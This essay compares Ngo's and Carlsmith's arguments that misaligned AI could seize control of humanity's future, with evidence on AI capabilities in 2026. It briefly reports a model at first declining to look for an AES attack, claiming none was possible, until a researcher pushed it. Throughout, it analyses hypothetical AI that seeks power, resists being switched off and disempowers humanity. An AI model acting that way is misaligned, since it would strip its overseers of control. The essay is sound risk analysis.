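# Two Arguments for AI Risk Compared: Ngo's Four Premises and Carlsmith's Six

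## The two arguments as their authors wrote them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One version of the worry is that people will build AI systems whose goals conflict with what people want, and that these systems will end up in control. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had warned of this danger in books published before 2020. Two later versions of the argument are split into numbered premises, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they reject. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave four premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave six and assigned a probability to each.

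### Ngo's four premises

Richard Ngo posted the introduction on 28 September 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field. He had been working full-time on technical safety research and was moving to a PhD to study arguments like this one, which he thought were more neglected. The "AGI" in his title stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose cognitive skills are general enough to carry over to tasks outside its training.

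Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing arguments. He writes in *AGI safety from first principles* that early work fits poorly with modern machine learning, in which engineers train a system on data instead of writing out its rules, and that more recent work was "scattered and brief". He had meant only to summarise other people's arguments, but the result, about 15,000 words long, came to represent his own views more than anyone else's. "First principles" means that he takes no earlier claim for granted, though much of the material is standard. His examples come mostly from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and he concedes that many of his arguments would no longer apply if the field moved away from machine learning.

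His claim is that "without a concerted effort to prevent it", there is a significant chance of all of the following:

1. We will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans, that is, superintelligent.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with ours: they will aim at outcomes that are undesirable by our standards, and will trade off against what we want.
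4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Intelligence here means the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, whether or not a system is inclined to do them. Premise 2 introduces that inclination. An autonomous agent pursues goals (Ngo breaks agency down into six traits), and a goal is large-scale if it is sensitive to effects over long times and large distances.

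Ngo restates the premises in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* and gives his reasons for them. He expects agents because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and he expects large-scale goals because goals learned in training will sometimes generalise to a wider scope. He expects misalignment "by default" because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The AIs would gain control through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. He says the likelihood of this depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well humans cooperate.

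Ngo sets no date and gives no probabilities, but he does rank his confidence in the premises, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He is most confident in premise 1, followed by 4, 3 and 2. He comes closest to giving a figure in a footnote, where he warns readers not to argue that AI safety would be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 percent. He says that most safety researchers think the chance is much higher, and that if it were so low, the field's concepts would probably be confused in some basic way.

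The words about a concerted effort limit the four-premise argument to what happens if humanity does not try hard to prevent catastrophe. A reader who expects a serious and successful effort can accept the whole argument and still expect no catastrophe.

### The species analogy

Ngo calls his case the "second species" argument. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. AIs will eventually become better than people at the tasks this control depends on. If they do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future". Russell calls the same idea the gorilla problem, because the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans decide.

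Carlsmith illustrates the argument with chimpanzees. Their fate is in human hands, supposedly because humans are smarter, not stronger. So chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans, and humans should be careful about building something smarter than themselves. He calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight", for several reasons. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species has limits. It is also debatable whether intelligence best explains the control humans do have, since a single uneducated human without tools would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

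The reason he gives most weight is that humans will control many aspects of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to direct the evolution of humans.

AI Impacts adds further objections in its 2024 reference page *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. It points out that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but haven't dominated them in any obvious sense, and that a calculator is better at sums than any human. It also suggests that humans may owe their position to culture, meaning their ability to communicate and to store information outside their heads, rather than to individual intelligence.

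The examples of mice, moths and calculators count against the crude idea that whatever is smarter takes charge. They are weaker objections to Ngo's wording, because he specifies that AIs would overtake people at the tasks humans use to keep control. Chimpanzees, by contrast, have no advanced technology to use against mice. If culture made humans dominant, AIs might come to have it too. Ngo expects cultural learning among many AGIs, along with their ability to copy themselves, to be important on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence.

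The point about steering is harder to answer, and Ngo grants that AI development and human evolution are not fully analogous. But Carlsmith adds that whether humans will control the process well enough is a substantially further question, and he finds the comparison between evolution and present machine learning "somewhat sobering". The dispute is then over how well developers can shape what their systems pursue. Both authors make that a separate premise, and neither needs the analogy to argue for it. In 2024 Carlsmith still recommended the analogy for occasions when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, while calling it "very far from airtight logic".

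### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as part of its Worldview Investigations project. He released it in April 2021 as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, with a note that the views were his own. He starts from the loose idea that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire", then tests one specific argument that humans will lose control of them.

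That argument concerns what he calls APS systems. The letters stand for three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
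- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, shows that a system can have one of these properties without the others. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board, and skill at Go confers no great power. A strategically aware planner could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off, and would use those predictions in its plans. Many smaller systems working together can also qualify as an APS system.

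Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low. It does not require superintelligence or even human-level ability in every domain, and he admits that some systems above it might not be very threatening. He wanted a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

With that term in hand, the six-premise argument runs as follows. By 2070:

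1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in deployment, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy, at least superficially.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, say by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
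5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe.

A system is deployed when it moves from development and testing into a position of real-world influence. The unintended behaviour in premises 3 and 4 must come from problems with a system's objectives, so a system that merely breaks down, or tries to do the right thing and fails, does not count. Carlsmith calls such behaviour "misaligned", whereas Ngo applies the word to goals. Loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach.

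In premise 3, Carlsmith claims that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that somebody would want to use. He does not claim that safe systems are impossible to build, or even that they are hard to build in absolute terms. "Safe" here means "practically PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking), which describes a system that does not seek power in misaligned ways on any input it will in fact receive. A system that would seize power only in circumstances that never arise therefore counts as safe.

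Carlsmith also changes the wording of premise 2. At the front of the report, the premise refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but when he assigns his probabilities, he mentions only incentives to build them. The difference matters because a laboratory can have strong reasons to build a system for study but weak reasons to release it.

### What "conditional" means

Carlsmith follows each premise after the first with a vertical bar and the numbers of the earlier premises, so that premise 4 ends with "| (1)–(3)". The bar means "given that". To judge premise 4, a reader has to suppose that premises 1 to 3 have turned out true and then ask how likely the damage is in that world. The probability that all six hold is the product of the answers:

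P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The probability entered for premise 4 should assume that the first three premises are true: APS systems are feasible, the incentives to build them are strong, and safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. A reader who is optimistic about alignment, largely because she doubts premise 3, might put the overall chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 at 10 percent. If she enters that figure for premise 4, she counts her doubt twice, since it already lowers her probability for premise 3. Assuming the first three premises, she might say 60 percent.

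Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5 percent, an estimate he had raised to above 10 percent by May 2022. His estimate is an unconditional forecast, unlike Ngo's "significant chance". It already accounts for whatever efforts people make to prevent the catastrophe, since the response to early failures affects how likely premises 4 and 5 are.

Carlsmith set the 2070 deadline to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. Most of his reasoning does not depend on the date, though he notes that a later deadline would make present-day systems weaker evidence about future ones.

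Carlsmith's draft drew criticism as soon as it appeared for putting a probability on each premise in a chain. One commenter could think of no great insight that had come from a six-step argument with a probability at each step, and contrasted this approach with Bostrom's habit of going over a single argument many times. Carlsmith replied that his aim was "humbler": to formulate an existing argument that people already took seriously and were spending a lot of money on, and to give rough estimates that others could dispute piece by piece. He added that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* can also be read as a multi-step argument, but without numbers, which leaves the implied probability of doom ambiguous. Ngo's "significant chance" is ambiguous in the same way.

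### A first match between the premises

Carlsmith says that, of the existing overall analyses, Ngo's is "probably most similar" to his own. He cites the second species argument and thanks Ngo for input on earlier stages of the project. He also credits a conversation with Ngo for the point that the best way to automate many tasks at once may be to train planning agents with a broad picture of how the world works, and then fine-tune them for particular jobs. Because Ngo influenced Carlsmith's report, agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the two men had worked independently.

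Carlsmith also lists some ways he departs from earlier writing on the subject, without saying which apply to Ngo. Two clearly do. Carlsmith attaches probabilities, and he focuses on power-seeking, whereas Ngo's premise 3 covers misaligned goals of any kind.

The table gives a first match, with N for Ngo's premises and C for Carlsmith's. The cases that follow test it.

| Ngo | Carlsmith | Why they seem to match |
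|---|---|---|
| N1: much more intelligent AIs | C1: APS systems become feasible | Each argument starts from very capable AI |
| N2: autonomous agents with large-scale goals | C1 and C2: APS systems become feasible; strong incentives to build and deploy them | Planning is part of the definition of an APS system, and the reasons to expect such planners come under C2 |
| N3: misaligned goals | C3: safe systems much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | Both concern the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what people intend |
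| N4: AIs gain control of humanity's future | C4 and C5: high-impact power-seeking; permanent disempowerment | Both end with humans losing control |
| No counterpart | C6: disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Ngo's numbered premises stop at control |

Some of these matches are loose. Ngo's premise 1 is that we *will* build the systems, while Carlsmith's is only that we could afford to. The boundaries between premises aren't fixed either. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument with three premises, dropping the one about incentives and combining the last three into one. Ngo may also partly cover C6, although the cell beside it is empty. He says that humanity would lose the chance of a worthwhile future, but in the informal statement before his numbered premises, and his premise 3 already describes the AIs' goals as undesirable by our standards.

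## AI that beats experts at some tasks: where each argument starts

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 outperform specialists in parts of mathematics, cryptography and programming, but people still direct and check much of the systems' work. These systems fall short of the capability described in Ngo's premise 1. Whether they reach the level in Carlsmith's premise 1 depends largely on how broadly one defines a "task".

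### Two thresholds

Premise 1 of Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* concerns AIs that are "much better than humans at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world". Under what Ngo calls the task-based approach, an AI does well at many tasks because developers optimised it for each one. He contrasts such AIs with ones that can understand a new task after little or no training on it. Being able to break every cipher would not be enough for a machine to satisfy his premise.

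It might satisfy a large part of Carlsmith's. His "advanced capability" condition requires a system to beat the best humans only at some power-conferring tasks, so a superb hacker that was poor at everything else would pass. (To count as an APS system it would also need agentic planning and strategic awareness.)

Carlsmith adds that the system should be enough to "~fully automate" the tasks, where the tilde means "nearly". This rules out a tool that only makes a good expert better. He doesn't explain why, but one reason is that an AI that needs people for the hard parts loses its advantage when they stop helping, which they presumably would if it turned against them.

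Carlsmith set the bar low so as not to leave out any dangerous system. Starting from superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, could have excluded some. For example, a million copies of a program that could hack and persuade better than anyone might be dangerous even if the program was useless at physics. The low bar also lets in some systems that threaten nobody, so passing it is closer to "necessary" for danger than "sufficient".

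In a footnote, Carlsmith names a more precise threshold that he favours, which is met when unaided machines can perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much closer to Ngo's premise, though Ngo doesn't mention cost. Carlsmith leaves this threshold out of his premise because he thinks the threat could arise sooner. He also concedes that the standard in his premise is imprecise, since the tasks that confer power change with society and technology. Skill at breaking ciphers, for instance, confers less power once every defender has an AI that can find the same weaknesses first.

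### What AI could do in 2026

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited, which effectively halved the scheme's key strength. For a small version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

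The person running the experiment was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and gave little help beyond project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. "Nearly fully automated" seems a fair description for this task. People did more of the work on Anthropic's second result, an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model first declined to look for an improvement on the grounds that none was possible, and a researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to find something worth publishing. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

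METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures something broader. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. But a model still fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, and METR compares models with skilled testers, while Carlsmith's condition refers to the best humans.

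Models did worse on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the unevenness to reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, which works best in fields like coding and mathematics where software can mark the answers. If that is right, some of the models' most impressive skills come from heavy practice at that kind of work, and so partly reflect Ngo's task-based approach. That approach doesn't fully explain them, since the model that attacked HAWK could also find and exploit flaws in almost any software Anthropic pointed it at.

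AI looks less capable in data from real work than it does on benchmarks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's research laboratory, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the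 one observed at Google.

There is evidence on the other side. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at that company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief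 credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the company's report from the previous month.

Even if the higher estimates are right, AI could double the pace of research while people still chose the direction and did the parts AI couldn't. The speed-up matters more for how soon AI might meet either threshold than for whether it already has.

Ngo's premise 1 is still a forecast, because models that cannot design a useful evaluation or do an employee's job are not much more intelligent than humans across the board, however good they are at attacking ciphers. They meet Carlsmith's capability condition if a task can be as narrow as "find a better attack on this signature scheme", but not if it must be as broad as "engineering" or "scientific research". The broad reading seems closer to what he meant, because his own examples are broad and an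 attack on a scheme that nobody had deployed confers no significant power. Of the tasks he lists, hacking is the one where models have the strongest case for meeting the condition.

### Feasible, or actually built

A "no" for the systems of 2026 would not refute Carlsmith's premise 1 either, because the premise is about what will become possible and financially feasible by 2070. It could even come true without anyone building an APS system. Ngo's premise is that we *will* build superintelligent AIs. Three hypothetical futures bring out the difference:

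| Future | N1 | C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent planners become affordable in 2060, but a worldwide ban holds and nobody ever builds one | False | True |
| By 2040 AI planners with strategic awareness automate hacking and persuasion, but AI never gets much better at anything else | False | True |
| APS systems first become feasible in 2080, and people build a superintelligent AI in 2085 | True | False |

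The ban matters most in practice. It makes Ngo's premise 1 false as an unconditional prediction, but it doesn't refute his argument, because he sets aside concerted efforts such as a worldwide ban.

Carlsmith's argument has no premise that people will build APS systems. His premise 2 is that they will have strong incentives to, which could remain true under a ban. A ban would clearly defeat his argument only at premise 4, which requires that some APS systems be deployed. Assigning a high probability to Carlsmith's premise 1 therefore doesn't imply agreement with Ngo's. Someone could be nearly certain that APS systems will be affordable by 2070 and still expect governments to prevent anyone from building them.

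### The 2070 date

Ngo sets no deadline, so the passing of any particular year can't prove his premise 1 false. This may help explain why he is most confident in this premise, although it demands far more capability than Carlsmith's. Given unlimited time, it requires only that progress continue and that people keep building AI. Carlsmith's premise fails if APS systems are still impossible or unaffordable to build in 2070.

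Carlsmith spent little time on the forecast and relied partly on other people's. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a model that extrapolated from trends in machine learning, using the human brain as a reference point. The model gave a probability above 65 percent that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2070. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast was a 54 percent chance of parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040.

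Depending on how the question was worded, experts surveyed for a 2017 paper gave a more than 30 percent or more than 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. But they gave only a 3 or 10 percent chance that all labour would be automated by then. Carlsmith called their views inconsistent and gave the exact numbers little weight. None of these forecasts was about APS systems, which are a much easier milestone to reach. Carlsmith's own estimate for APS systems was about 65 percent, and he thought anything below 10 percent "weirdly confident".

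AI progress since then suggests that the deadline allowed more time than was needed. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that METR's time horizon for software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of December. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts "much too conservative", though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

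Naam's figures temper this but don't change the outlook for 2070. If horizons in real work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, a 41-fold gap would mean a delay of about 19 months. He finds that the horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the true delay would be longer, but 2070 is more than four decades away. The larger uncertainty is whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that need judgement, which we can't tell from METR's trend line.

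### What the low threshold costs later

If AI met Carlsmith's threshold by automating hacking but was mediocre at everything else, his premise 1 would be true. But premise 5 requires APS systems to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and systems with such narrow skills might never manage that against governments, armies and other AI. Carlsmith asks readers to keep this possibility in mind when they assign probabilities.

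Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 90 percent chance of reaching the low threshold in premise 1 by 2070 and a 45 percent chance of reaching a much higher one. Suppose also that Carlsmith's remaining premises have a combined probability of 20 percent if AI passes the higher threshold, and zero if it doesn't. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.45 × 0.2, or 9 percent. To get that result, a reader who enters 90 percent for premise 1 must enter 10 percent for the remaining premises combined. If she pictures superintelligence while judging them and enters 20 percent, she gets 18 percent, twice the chance her own beliefs imply.

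Ngo's argument has less of this problem. By premise 4, the reader has already supposed that the AIs are superintelligent, so it is easier to believe that they would gain control. The difficulty is in premise 1 instead. The comparison with other species also fits Ngo's starting point better. Carlsmith suggests that the idea of "playing with fire" may require fuller automation of human cognitive abilities than his own capability condition implies.

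The plausibility of Carlsmith's later premises also depends on when APS systems first become feasible, because those premises cover every APS system deployed up to 2070, not just the first and weakest. If the first becomes feasible in 2030, developers would have forty years to build stronger ones, but if it becomes feasible in 2068, systems that barely qualify as APS would have to cause nearly all the damage.

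## Automating a chief executive: agency, long-term goals and the incentive to build agents

An AI that outperforms every expert might still only answer the questions people put to it. Both arguments therefore need a step from ability to agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Ngo's premise 2 predicts autonomous agents with large-scale goals. Carlsmith includes planning in his definition of an APS system, then argues in his premise 2 that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. Both use the job of a chief executive as an example, but they imagine automating it in different ways.

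### One executive or four programs

Ngo thinks developers would find it very hard to train an AI directly for a chief executive's job, because an executive has to analyse and act on such a wide range of information. He expects a general AI to do the job using skills it learned on other tasks. The AI would also need both the ability and the motivation to choose its actions based on their worldwide consequences over years or decades.

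In a toy example, Carlsmith splits a chief executive's job among several programs. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings, and another generates plans with high predicted earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further programs. None of these four programs individually plans to raise earnings by legal and ethical means, but the system they form does, with strategic awareness, because engineers designed it to.

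No single program here has the motivation that Ngo describes. The long-term focus comes from how far ahead the earnings program forecasts, which an engineer could presumably cut from ten years to one.

Carlsmith's argument still applies to an AI executive built this way, since he counts the whole assembly as an agent. The design does allow people to step in, for instance by having human judges review the plans. But Carlsmith thinks competition may push companies to remove them as the programs get faster and human reviewers become the main source of delay.

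### Six traits and two properties

Ngo considered several existing accounts of agency before giving his own. One describes an agent as something that maximises a "utility function", a score for how good each outcome is. He found this too broad to be informative, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. He instead lists six traits, each a matter of degree, as a starting point rather than a complete definition. The table lists them alongside agentic planning and strategic awareness, the two properties that Carlsmith adds to advanced capability.

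| Ngo's trait | What an agent with the trait does | Nearest property in Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | Strategic awareness, which demands more |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Agentic planning |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Agentic planning |
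| Scale | Takes account of effects over large distances and long times | None |
| Coherence | Works as a unified whole towards the plan it judges best | Agentic planning, loosely |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | Agentic planning, loosely |

Planning and consequentialism match well. Carlsmith means the kind of thinking involved in arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it writes the plan in pursuit of a goal.

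Self-awareness is a weaker condition than strategic awareness, because a system could be self-aware and still understand very little about money, computing power or human institutions. As an example of a system that lacks self-awareness, Ngo imagines an advanced physics model, trained on abstract data, whose picture of the world doesn't include itself. Such a system couldn't work out what would happen if somebody switched it off.

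Carlsmith's definition matches coherence and flexibility only loosely, because it requires just that a system carry out its plans. The system may have different objectives in different circumstances, and it may plan a single action and then stop.

### Scale and time horizon

Carlsmith leaves scale out on purpose, saying he is not assuming that an agentic planner's objectives are "long-term". A superb hacking system might plan for one hour at a time, give no weight to anything that happens afterwards, and understand exactly what controlling more computers would let it do within the hour. It would be an APS system, but it wouldn't fit Ngo's premise 2.

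Later in his report, Carlsmith considers short-term objectives, which he calls "myopic", as a possible safety measure. A myopic planner has less reason to seize power, which usually takes time to gain and use, and less reason to behave well now so that people will trust it later. But Carlsmith expects people and institutions to want to automate their long-term aims, and he thinks training on tasks with many steps will probably produce long-term objectives whether or not developers want them. Myopia is a coarse property, so it may be easier to instil and check for than most, but an extremely capable myopic system could still do a lot of harm in an hour.

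If every powerful AI turned out to be like the one-hour hacker, Ngo's premise 2 would be false and his argument would fail, but Carlsmith's premises 1 and 2 could both still be true. The discovery would count against Carlsmith's premise 3, because safe systems would be easier to build. Ngo's premise 2 was first matched with Carlsmith's premises 1 and 2, but the part about large-scale goals belongs with Carlsmith's premise 3.

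Carlsmith has since moved closer to Ngo. In a February 2025 essay, part of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, he lists an "adequate time horizon" among the conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries him. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it might not have time. He also adds the condition that the AI must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, which is much like Ngo's coherence.

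It is harder to say how much of the market will want AIs with long horizons. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for unlimited horizons, and thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. But he expects some customers to ask for things like "help this company grow over the next five years", which is a chief executive's job. Throughout the series, he has in mind AIs that pursue objectives over more than about a month, a much shorter threshold than Ngo's "years or decades". A five-year goal for one company is also narrower in scope than a goal for the whole world. A human executive's decisions can affect people on every continent even if the executive considers only how those decisions affect the firm.

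### How small tasks could produce large goals

Nobody can train an AI by letting it run a thousand companies for ten years each. Ngo accepts that training tasks will be much smaller and shorter than many of the tasks people care about, so training won't select directly for large-scale goals. But he argues that goals learned on small tasks can expand into large-scale ones.

He first distinguishes a system's "design objective", the task developers select it to do well, from any goals the system itself has. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complex societies, but no insect has the goal of sustaining one. A trading program could likewise accumulate money without understanding what money does.

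Ngo thinks an AI's goals, if it has any, will be built from the concepts it has learned and will generalise as those concepts do. An AI trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes towards simulated objects to their counterparts in the much larger real world. One always rewarded for accumulating resources might come to aim to amass as many as possible. AIs trained in competition might keep trying to outdo each other at any scale. Ngo cites human ambition as a precedent, since some people want to influence the world for centuries, although evolution never selected anyone for caring about events that far ahead. He also expects researchers to deliberately encourage this kind of generalisation, because jobs like the executive's depend on it.

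One reader objected that even modest goals seem to lead to extreme behaviour, citing a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to settle a mathematical question converts the solar system into computers. Ngo replied that the thought experiment leaves unclear what it means to "give" an AI a goal. If an AI is rewarded for solving problems and never has a chance to seize resources during training, it might learn only the goal of solving problems by thinking about them.

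He compared this with putting a cup on a table. If that required him to bring about world peace first, he would give up, because the goal came with a context that no longer applied. He conceded that "large-scale" may be the wrong word, since part of what matters is how an agent thinks about its goal. Another reader suggested that the difference lies in how agentic the system is, not in its goals.

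Ngo was unsure whether training would by default produce goals that stay within their context, but he thought such goals were more natural for a task like managing a particular factory. This weakens his own example of an AI chief executive, because running a company is in many ways like managing a factory. An AI executive would develop goals that reach far beyond the firm only if something else caused it to, such as competition during training or a deliberate effort to make it think on a larger scale.

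Ngo also doubts that agency comes automatically with intelligence. He sees it as a set of abilities that won't arise unless training selects for them. He bases this partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often easy for AI, and vice versa. People find scientific research hard but have goals and desires naturally, because evolution selected our ancestors for acting on the world. AI might therefore be able to do research before it has goals and desires. Ngo can imagine language models that answer questions no human can, yet have none of his six traits of agency.

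But he also thinks developers are likely to train AI in open-ended environments, where systems that plan further ahead do better, and that this would select for agency. His doubts help explain why he has less confidence in this premise than in any other. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he adds that his arguments about AI goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism. He doesn't see how to avoid it entirely, because humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence.

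### Flammable tables

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build APS systems, and puts the most weight on their usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a war involves choosing actions by their likely results, often with little room for trial and error. Anyone who wants AI to do these things will want it to plan, and to understand the people and institutions it deals with. Even an AI that only made predictions might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

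The techniques available to developers may also lead them to build agents. For the many tasks with little training data, the most efficient approach may be to adapt a general planner to each one, as Ngo suggested to Carlsmith. Training on huge amounts of internet text, a standard method, also makes it hard to keep an AI ignorant of its strategic situation.

The remaining reason is that planning and strategic awareness could appear as by-products in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text. This seems to conflict with Ngo's view that agency needs selection. But the two are compatible if planning helps a system predict text, because training would then select for planning indirectly. Carlsmith doesn't rely heavily on by-products, so the disagreement matters less. He says he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems aren't uniquely useful.

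Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly enough to cover all three reasons. In his example, if people will pay well for tables and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much, or more, for fire-resistant ones. So his premise 2 could be true even if every customer would prefer an AI that doesn't plan.

Carlsmith gives the premise a probability of 80 percent. Most of the remaining 20 percent covers the possibility that planning and strategic awareness may not be very useful, even for tasks that seem to require them. Collections of specialised programs might do the work without forming an agent, or neural networks might do it without planning in the relevant sense. He thinks people have often wrongly predicted that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task. In 2021, for example, it was unclear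 whether the AI that played the strategy game StarCraft used high-level planning, though one might have expected the game to demand it. Developers could also prefer other kinds of systems because APS systems are dangerous.

Carlsmith's 80 percent covers only incentives to *build* APS systems, while his opening version says "build and deploy." His main reason is still usefulness, which concerns what AI could do once people put it to work. The attraction of deploying a system is part of premise 3.

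Ngo treats incentives as one reason to believe his premise 2, not as a separate premise. As long as alignment problems don't become serious until AI is close to general intelligence, he expects economic pressure to push researchers towards whatever training produces the most agentic AIs, because those will be the most useful. But premise 2 could be true without that pressure, since a university might build an agent with large-scale goals out of curiosity. Companies might also badly want AI executives while training kept producing systems with no goals beyond the end of the day. Carlsmith's premise 2 would then be true and Ngo's false.

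Carlsmith accepts that his own argument doesn't cover every case either. He mentions that scientific curiosity could lead to a catastrophe without strong incentives, so his total is a lower bound. The premise about incentives has little effect on his arithmetic. With it, premises 2 and 3 multiply to 32 percent, while in the shorter version of the argument, which leaves incentives out, he gives the corresponding single step 35 percent.

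### Agents and teams in 2026

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, and he took this as possible evidence that such properties might not matter much to the economy. The evidence now suggests that they do. By 2025, Carlsmith thought that AI agents already planned, carried out their plans and aimed at real outcomes, at least in weak forms. The best public models of late 2026 can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that developers have also begun to combine agents into teams for software engineering, data analysis and customer service.

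This is good evidence that people want AI that can plan for hours or days, and it makes Carlsmith's 80 percent estimate look cautious. It is much weaker evidence for Ngo's premise about large-scale goals, because an agent can finish a day's programming without caring what happens next year.

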